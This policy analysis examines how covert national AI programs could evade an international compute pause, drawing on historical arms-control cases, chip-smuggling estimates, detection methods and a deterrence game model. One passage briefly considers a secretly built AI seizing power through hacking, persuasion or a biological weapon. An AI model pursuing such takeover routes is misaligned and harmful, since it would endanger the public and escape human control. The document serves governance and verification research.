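The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian biotechnology organization, to expand its weapons work. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, which some Western scientists found plausible for years. The West learned how big the program was only in 1989, when the director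 of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. By then it had been running for about 15 years without inspections, which the treaty didn't provide for.

Iraq hid a nuclear program from international inspectors for about ten years. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the government began a secret effort to enrich uranium that eventually employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. The inspectors checked declared material in declared buildings, while undeclared work went on elsewhere at Tuwaitha. The program came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let inspectors go almost anywhere. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites.

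Libya's program was smaller and depended on imports. In the mid-1990s it began buying centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, and it eventually ordered parts for about 10,000 machines. British and American intelligence infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying parts to Libya to be stopped. Libya gave up the program two months later. In roughly eight years, it had assembled only small test groups of centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had been visiting its research reactor but had missed both the purchases and earlier undeclared experiments at the same center.

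### What carries over to AI

These programs were exposed by a defector, a lost war and a leak from a supplier, not by routine inspection, and a joint project can't count on any such event happening in time. A program can also stay hidden for longer than 15 years, because we only know about the ones that somebody found.

The biggest difference is that an AI program needs chips that only a few factories can make. A biological weapons program can grow its material from a small culture in equipment that vaccine makers also use, so investigators have no production total to compare with what they find. For an AI program, they can subtract the chips they have located from the number the factories made to see how many are unaccounted for. Libya is the closest precedent, since it also relied on a few foreign suppliers.

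Other differences favor the hider. An AI program leaves no microbes or uranium particles behind, and its chips look exactly like legal ones. If only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, the program also has far fewer potential defectors than Biopreparat had. Iraq had no bomb after ten years of secret work, but that might be plenty of time for an AI program with enough chips.

### How many chips China could hide from a deal

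A supplement to AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates how much compute China could secretly keep out of the plan's 2029 agreement with the United States. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. On those assumptions, China could have diverted between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) by the time the deal begins, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of it. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting anything inspectors find later.

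In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% is therefore 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the median of 0.75% is 1.5 million. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5% for the untraced share is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is closer to a worst case than to the median.

"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard. After Sverdlovsk, American officials suspected for a decade that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they couldn't prove it. A hidden stock of 1.5 million might likewise leave the United States suspicious but unable to convince anyone else.

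A stock that size would also be a huge undertaking, with about 30% more computing power than Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. It would cost about $45 billion, including buildings, at the earlier figure of $30,000 per H100-equivalent. It would need about 1.2 gigawatts of electricity with Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 3.1 with the Huawei chips at Horinger, though China could spread that demand over many sites.

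China would have trouble taking so many chips from its own factories unnoticed. Hiding 1.5 million in the year before a 2029 deal would take more than Huawei's whole output for 2028, if Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese-made memory is right. China would have to get many of the chips from abroad, or make far more of its own than Epoch AI expects.

A secret program couldn't make up for a shortage of AI chips by using ordinary devices. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A's forecasters estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world, which no government could use secretly.

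The 1.5 million figure is an informed guess. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain.

The estimate also covers only China. If a Western project left China out, China wouldn't need to hide anything, and the question would be what the members could hide from one another. Most of them have so few chips that they could hide very little. But the United States has most of the world's AI chips and the companies that design them, so it could probably hide more than China could.

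### What smuggling suggests about the estimate

Past smuggling gives some indication of how many chips can go missing. On April 29, 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China at the time and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about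 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false accusations and undetected cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range includes both 10% and 80%, and the total would be eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000.

The second method uses evidence from inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by how much each one sells, which gives a median estimate of 700,000. CNAS (2025) made an earlier estimate from similar evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

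Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also finds that chips reach China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

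These chips were hidden from Washington, but Chinese customs officers recorded some of them. Most of them probably belong to companies that use them for ordinary business. The Chinese government would have to collect them to use them in a secret program, and there are signs that it already takes an interest. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies get advanced chips. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces links between Megaspeed and past Chinese state investment. A state that helps to obtain chips is more likely to know where they are, though neither source is evidence of a secret frontier program.

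Smuggling so far makes Plan A's interval look optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that 3% of world compute has been smuggled, more than twice the top of the interval. Even if every public accusation is true, and investigators therefore know about 282,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, the other 380,000 or so are 1.7% of the world total, which is still above the interval. Plan A assumes much better enforcement than the United States has managed, and it would also have inspectors in China, which smugglers have never faced. The main uncertainty in the estimate is how much those two changes would help. A secret state program would also be harder to count than smuggling, because it wouldn't advertise as smugglers do.

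Hoarding chips early would gain China little, however, because the world's stock grows so fast. All the chips smuggled in through 2025 would be only 0.33% of the scenario's 2029 total. To reach the median, China would have to hide more than twice that amount, and most of it would have to be recent. Observers should therefore watch chip sales most closely in the year or two before a deal, when everyone can see it coming.

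### What a hidden stock could train

At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.9×10^28 FLOP a year. They could repeat GPT-4's training run in about nine hours and reach 10^28 FLOP, the level earlier sections used for a paused project, in just over six months. A project that paused at that level today would therefore have almost no protection against a program with this many chips.

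By 2029 the project could have paused at a much higher capability level. Suppose that level took 10^30 FLOP to reach, which half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents could perform in under ten months. The fourth column of the table uses the waiting-time formula to give the secret program's wait, first if compute requirements fall threefold a year and then if they fall tenfold. After the wait, the program would need up to a year to train the model.

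The last column covers research instead of training. It gives the time a hidden stock of chips, working alone, would need to match a year of AI research by half the world's chips running at full speed. A stock of 1.5 million chips would be one sixty-seventh the size of that half and, by the square-root rule in Gan's model, would do research about one eighth as fast.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | FLOP a year | Wait for the paused level | Time to do one year of full-speed research |
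|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Plan A's interval | 200,000 | 2.5×10^27 | 5.4 or 2.6 years | 22 years |
| Plan A's scenario | 500,000 | 6.3×10^27 | 4.6 or 2.2 years | 14 years |
| All chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 8.3×10^27 | 4.4 or 2.1 years | 12 years |
| Plan A's median | 1.5 million | 1.9×10^28 | 3.6 or 1.7 years | 8 years |
| Top of Plan A's interval | 2.8 million | 3.5×10^28 | 3.0 or 1.5 years | 6 years |

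The waits in the fourth column assume that methods keep improving at today's pace, which a deal would be meant to prevent. They also assume that the program has to train the model itself, but a member government might not have to. If one of its own companies had a model at the paused level, the government could copy the weights and would only have the research left to do.

Plan A bases its claim that a hidden program would need more than a decade on that research. In the discussion of the scenario, a reader calculated that its secret Chinese program reaches superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why a year's worth of work should take ten years or more. An author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the program has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The pause takes full effect in 2030, so the program needs about 14 years. The square-root rule also gives 14 years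 for that much compute, but 500,000 is only a third of the plan's own median estimate. The rule gives eight years for the median and six for the top of the interval. A joint project that planned to finish within a decade might therefore be too slow.

Leaked research would shorten these times, and inspectors who found some of the chips would lengthen them. The date of the deal matters as much as either factor. If the deal began when only two months of full-speed research remained before superintelligence, the median stock could do that work in about 16 months, but if three years remained, it would need almost 25 years. One of the plan's authors therefore worries much more about secret programs if the deal comes late.

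All of this assumes that AI keeps improving in roughly the way it does now. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asks whether a secret program could rush to build something more like a brain, and points out that the fictional company in *AI 2027*, the team's earlier scenario, used 4×10^28 FLOP to develop its most advanced AI. The median stock could perform that much computation in about two years. The reply is that sudden leaps using far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. One possible reason, though, is that the plan would give the world enormous numbers of expert-level AIs and publish what they discover. Its limits on algorithmic research would have to hold for years to keep those AIs from finding such a method.

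### A growing project and a paused one

If the joint project keeps growing, a hidden stock of chips soon becomes too small to matter. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the project's stock grew at that rate and the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, the median hidden program could train a model at the project's 2029 level after 3.6 years. By then the project would have 27 times its 2029 computing power and the same improved methods.

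Even a national project much smaller than the one in Plan A would have far more computing power than the hidden program. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, 18 times the median hidden stock. A training run that took such a project 100 days would take the hidden program almost five years.

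If the project has paused, the same hidden stock of chips threatens it more every year, because methods improve while the level of capability the secret program has to match stays fixed. But the chips also wear out. One participant in the discussion guesses that most fail after about five years of use. If so, a program that needed eight years would have to replace nearly its whole stock at least once, and each new purchase would be another chance for somebody to notice.

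### If the declared world dismantled its chips

Some critics of Plan A would go further than a pause. One participant suggests that the United States and China destroy a large part of their chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make new ones. Rebuilding the industry would take years, so neither country could quickly resume the race.

Countries can't destroy hidden chips they haven't found, so destroying declared chips would increase a secret program's share of the world's AI compute. Suppose the declared stock fell from 200 million H100-equivalents to 2 million. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would have the same computing power as before, but its share of the world's AI compute would rise from about 0.75% to about 43%. If half the remaining declared chips were used for AI research, the secret program would have more research compute than everyone else combined. The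 others would also have far fewer AIs to defend themselves with, and no factories from which to order more chips.

One Plan A author thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret program little advantage in a world full of declared chips, but might give it a large one after the declared chips were dismantled. If negotiations over restarting AI dragged on through the 2030s, the program might make its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. Its 100,000 chips would then do as much as 1 to 10 million chips do today.

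The participant who proposed dismantling is less worried, partly because a government frightened enough to destroy its own chip factories probably wouldn't want a secret program, and might expect to be bombed if it were caught running one. The better argument is that in a dismantled world, a secretly built AI would first have to build chips and robots, whereas in Plan A's world it could take over part of a huge existing stock. Others would probably see the construction and have time to respond, unless the AI could win by hacking, persuasion or a biological weapon.

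Fear is a weaker safeguard. Another participant replied that each country can still gain power by building AI somewhat more capable than the treaty allows. Frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon even though it had as much reason as anyone to fear a plague.

A secret program would not need hidden chips if it could misuse declared ones that inspectors had already counted. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the plan would let more and more companies and countries collect enough compute and software for a very fast intelligence explosion. One of them could start the explosion secretly and have superintelligence within a week.

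Dismantling declared chips therefore makes sense only if their secret use is a greater threat than hidden chips. If monitors can reliably tell what declared chips are doing, the members are safer keeping enough of them to stay well ahead of any stock that China or the United States might have hidden. Without that ability, even a complete count of the world's chips would give the project little protection.

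## Detecting a secret program

A search for a secret AI program should start at the chip factories. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how arms inspectors did this with missiles. For thirteen years, beginning in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. They didn't have to search the country for missiles from that factory, because every missile had to pass them on its way out.

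For AI, the work would go in this order:

1. Count the AI chips that leave the factories, and use sales records to trace the ones already sold.
2. Make owners declare their chips, and compare the declarations with the sales records.
3. Look for undeclared sites with satellite images, electricity records and intelligence.
4. Visit suspicious sites and question people who might know about them.

The first two steps show how many chips are missing, and the other two are meant to find them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a monitored building. Governments could also buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere.

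The count has to be very accurate. A 1% error in Plan A's world total for 2029 would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the plan's median estimate of what China could hide. A project without China would also lack access to Huawei's records. A 20% error in its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why chips are easier to follow than buildings

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips instead of searching for data centers. First, a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Second, data centers do much besides AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of their electricity use in 2024. Inspectors who visited them all would waste most of their time and would want to enter buildings that run classified government networks. Third, fewer than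 20 factories make the relevant chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. If the first job fails, inspectors can switch off the monitored site. If the second fails, governments can halt production, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines and memory they require. Finding hidden chips has no fallback, and it gets much harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

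Tracking new chips also makes the search easier. If every new chip is tracked, inspectors only have to find those hidden before the agreement began, and those will wear out. This assumes that a secret program can't use ordinary gaming chips and that nobody can build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory is infeasible today but could become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to violate the agreement.

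Once chips are in place, inspectors can count them and install cameras to make sure they stay there. This requires access to the building but no new technology. Inspectors could instead locate a chip remotely, using servers around the world that send it signals and estimate its distance from how quickly it replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so this method can't be used until chips are more secure.

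### How many chips can be traced today

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the "China" category and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

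A million chips is about 5% of the total, while the upper end of Plan A's interval for China's hidden computing power is 1.4%. So inspectors would have to do several times better than researchers who rely on public sources. That seems possible, since they could demand sales records that companies don't publish.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for very large data centers.

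### What satellites and electricity records can find

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as features that distinguish AI data centers when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is hiding the sites.

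Larger computing sites are easier to spot, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and doesn't look distinctive from outside.

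Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Data centers use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. In 2023, the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to check. It had 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of power. Inspectors also need the local power company's help, which a hostile government can refuse.

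The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

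The test may be too optimistic in other ways. A perfect hit rate doesn't rule out false alarms, and recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites because no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. That 100-megawatt threshold is ten times the size at which satellites are supposed to work, and companies in the United States mostly aren't trying to hide their data centers.

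Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say that they did not investigate concealment thoroughly and that this range is very uncertain.

A limit in megawatts also allows different amounts of computing depending on the chips. Huawei's chips use so much power that a site like Horinger would reach 10 megawatts with only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. But the computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If the compute needed to train a given capability also falls threefold a year, the effective training compute of a 10-megawatt site grows almost fivefold a year, or about 110-fold in three years. A site that is harmless today could be dangerous by then and look the same from above.

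### Proposed limits compared with what inspectors can find

The size of the smallest site inspectors have to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals for training limits. MIRI's draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27 and require a license above 10^25. Members of Forethought's joint project would also need approval above 10^27.

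The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit at 40% utilization.

| Limit | Proposals | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI | 4 weeks | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10 months | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*, Forethought | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

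Satellites can help a great deal in detecting violations of the highest limit, because passing 10^27 FLOP within a year at one site would take about 80,000 H100-equivalents, well above the smallest size that satellites can usually find. Satellites are little help with MIRI's limit, which a site too small to recognize from above could pass in a month. MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring registration of clusters so small that one at the registration limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can reliably find unregistered clusters of that size, so the draft depends on counting chips.

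The highest limit won't stay easy to enforce. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. If they fall tenfold a year, it will reach that level in three years. An agreement meant to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower its limit until satellites were no longer much use for detecting violations.

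A secret program's research is harder to find than its training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The paper describes clusters that small as effectively undetectable. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

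### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to train one model at many small sites connected over the internet, so that no single site broke the size limit. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that it is feasible even over slow connections. The method wastes more computing power as sites are added, so the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. It is therefore a serious problem for an agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a much smaller one if the limit is 10^27. The simulation extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, though Rahman mostly chose pessimistic assumptions about how well such training would work.

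Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower programs and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI, where Rahman works, has added the memory rule to its draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the rule nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. A frontier-scale operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

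That judgment is more convincing for human sources than for satellites. Suppose a government hid 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 150 sites, and each site had an independent 2% chance of discovery in a given year. The chance that all of them would stay hidden is about 5%. If the government used 300 sites half as large, and each was half as likely to be found, the chance would still be about 5%. Smaller sites help the government only if the risk at each one falls faster than its size. The risk from satellites does, because a small enough site is practically invisible to them, but the risk from informers may not, since even a small site needs people to install and repair the machines.

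If inspectors find one site, its owner can deny that it belongs to a larger program. The inspectors would then have to link it to other sites through purchases, staff or network records.

### Data centers under the sea

Some analysts worry that a state could hide a data center underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and concluded that this is possible but a poor choice. Large training runs need constant repairs by hand, which are extremely difficult underwater. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed would try it.

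An underwater site might be nearly impossible to detect once it was running. Building it would be much harder to hide, because only a limited number of shipyards and specialized ships can do the work, and monitors can watch them from space. Later repairs would probably reveal it too. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ones that look like ordinary industrial buildings are more likely, because they are easier to build and maintain, but they still advise intelligence agencies to monitor underwater projects.

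### Human sources and challenge inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually confirm compliance on its own. Three involve people, and governments could use them right away: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The other three check what declared chips are doing, through security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. A member could run a secret program on declared chips, so a joint project needs at least some of these technical checks. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

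*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers first among its methods for finding covert projects. It suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards work well in companies, where many employees know something and few are deeply loyal. Baker and colleagues warn that the effect depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The hardest case is a small program with carefully chosen staff, whose government watches them and their families.

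Inspectors who get a tip need the right to act on it quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever used that right. A joint project could adopt the same rule, but its members might be just as reluctant to accuse one another.

### When better inspection exposes secrets

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they need. Some need little or no access, while others depend on the inspected country's approval. The methods that need access can reveal things that satellites can't, but governments resist them.

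Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better inspection can make an agreement harder to reach. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can gather chips, which data centers do military work and how a company organizes its research. AI makes this worse, because software that can spot a forbidden run in routine records can also spot other things in them. The inspected country responds by handing over less, so its rival has more doubts and asks for more access. Opponents can then cite those doubts as proof that the agreement will never work.

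Negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into a similar problem. Instruments in the early 1960s couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cover only training runs large enough to detect from outside.

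*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article published by AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of chip use. It argues that the inspectors' governments would already know much of what they saw, because states can easily steal AI companies' secrets. To find hidden projects, the article proposes comparing chip makers' production and sales records with declared chips, then checking satellite images and electricity use.

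This is a good reply for commercial secrets, and an even stronger one inside a joint project, whose members would already share much of their frontier research. It is much weaker for military secrets. A reader of the article objected that inspectors would never get into a classified site. The answer was that a government that refuses entry gives others a reason to sabotage the site, as has happened with nuclear enrichment plants. But many governments have classified computers that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and few would sign an agreement that made those computers targets.

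Counting chips is a reasonable compromise because it reveals less than reading a laboratory's records. A count still shows a rival how much computing power a country could mobilize, but chip makers' sales records already reveal part of that. The project could save its most intrusive inspections for cases where the count reveals a discrepancy.

Daley also wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Nobody has shown that this can work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley therefore suggests that governments, companies and scientists start testing monitoring methods together before negotiators take fixed positions. The scientists who did this for nuclear tests took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

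Any detection method the members choose has to work before the training run ends. Daley notes that if inspectors find a forbidden run after its owner has copied the finished model, they have found it too late to give warning. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.

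## Setting enough monitoring to deter secret work

Inspectors will miss some secret programs, but they can still deter a government from starting one if the government expects cheating to leave it worse off, on average, than complying. That depends on how likely other countries are to find out, and whether they would do so in time to respond. Gan models this as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause, and uses the model to calculate how much monitoring is enough.

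### The temptation to cheat

One country is six months ahead, and the other would need 12 months to catch up if the first made no further progress. At a public review, each government decides whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. The table shows what each choice is worth to the government making it.

| | The other government pauses | The other government advances |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
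| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan sets the value of surviving at 1 and the value of controlling the future at another 4. The two countries share the 4 evenly unless one of them breaks out alone. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving and loses 0.2, so the pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each.

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

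Monitoring gives the victim a chance to respond. If the victim finds the secret program within the response window, it resumes its own development, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The response window is the cheat's catch-up time minus the time the victim needs to restart. If monitors would find a secret program at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

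### Enough to deter and cheap enough to accept

Cheating doesn't pay if its average value is no more than 2.5:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. With a 12-month window and no delay in restarting, monitors need to average at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they would take an average of 31 months to find a secret program and would have a 32% chance of finding it in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

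A secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement therefore protects its members only if governments weigh the odds roughly as the game assumes. A reckless leader, or one who expected to evade the inspectors, might attempt one anyway.

The members could monitor more, but monitoring costs each country 27 times m in the game's units. Cutting a secret advance's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from the pause (2.5 instead of 1.0). Neither government will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a secret advance that began on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time.

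An agreement is possible only if the monitoring rate needed to deter cheating is below the highest rate both governments will pay for. The two rates are equal when the window is 6.9 months long. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Why an agreement weakens with age

Catch-up time shrinks as both countries add chips during the pause, so deterring a cheat takes more and more monitoring.

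| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would refuse to pay for enough monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause.

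Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, which is too late for a new secret program to catch up before the example's 36-month pause ends. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If chips doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would fall to month 10.9.

A delay in restarting also lowers the limit, to 14.8 months if the victim needs one month and to 10.9 if it needs two. If members had to give the four months' notice of withdrawal that Finke recommends before resuming development, the agreement would last less than four months.

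An inspection standard that works at the beginning can also fail later. Suppose the members promise to find any secret program within 10 months. That is fast enough for a program that starts on the first day, when catching up takes 12 months, but one that started a year later would overtake the leader before the 10 months were up.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither government would pay for that much. Both would if monitoring cost half as much, but Gan's formulas imply that the agreement would then last only about five months.

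Members of a joint project may be even more closely matched, because they share its research. If two countries are equally advanced, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, and no inspector could act fast enough to prevent that. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is decisive, the members can't deter cheating on terms they would accept.

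### How far to trust the example

The payoffs are invented, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, neither government would find deterrence worthwhile, even on the first day. A treaty therefore shouldn't use the 18.9-month figure. The finding that the response window shrinks as chips accumulate is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

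The game may also overstate the temptation to cheat. It assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the paused leader, but in Gan's model of AI progress the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating is only as valuable as the game assumes if a government can use a temporary lead, for example to disable its rival's programs.

Deterrence also depends on whether the victim would resume development. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. But a government that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe might prefer to stay paused and let the cheat win. In the scenario behind Gan's model, racing is much more dangerous than in the example, so the threat to resume becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. If racing is much safer than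 that scenario assumes, the threat is believable immediately, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

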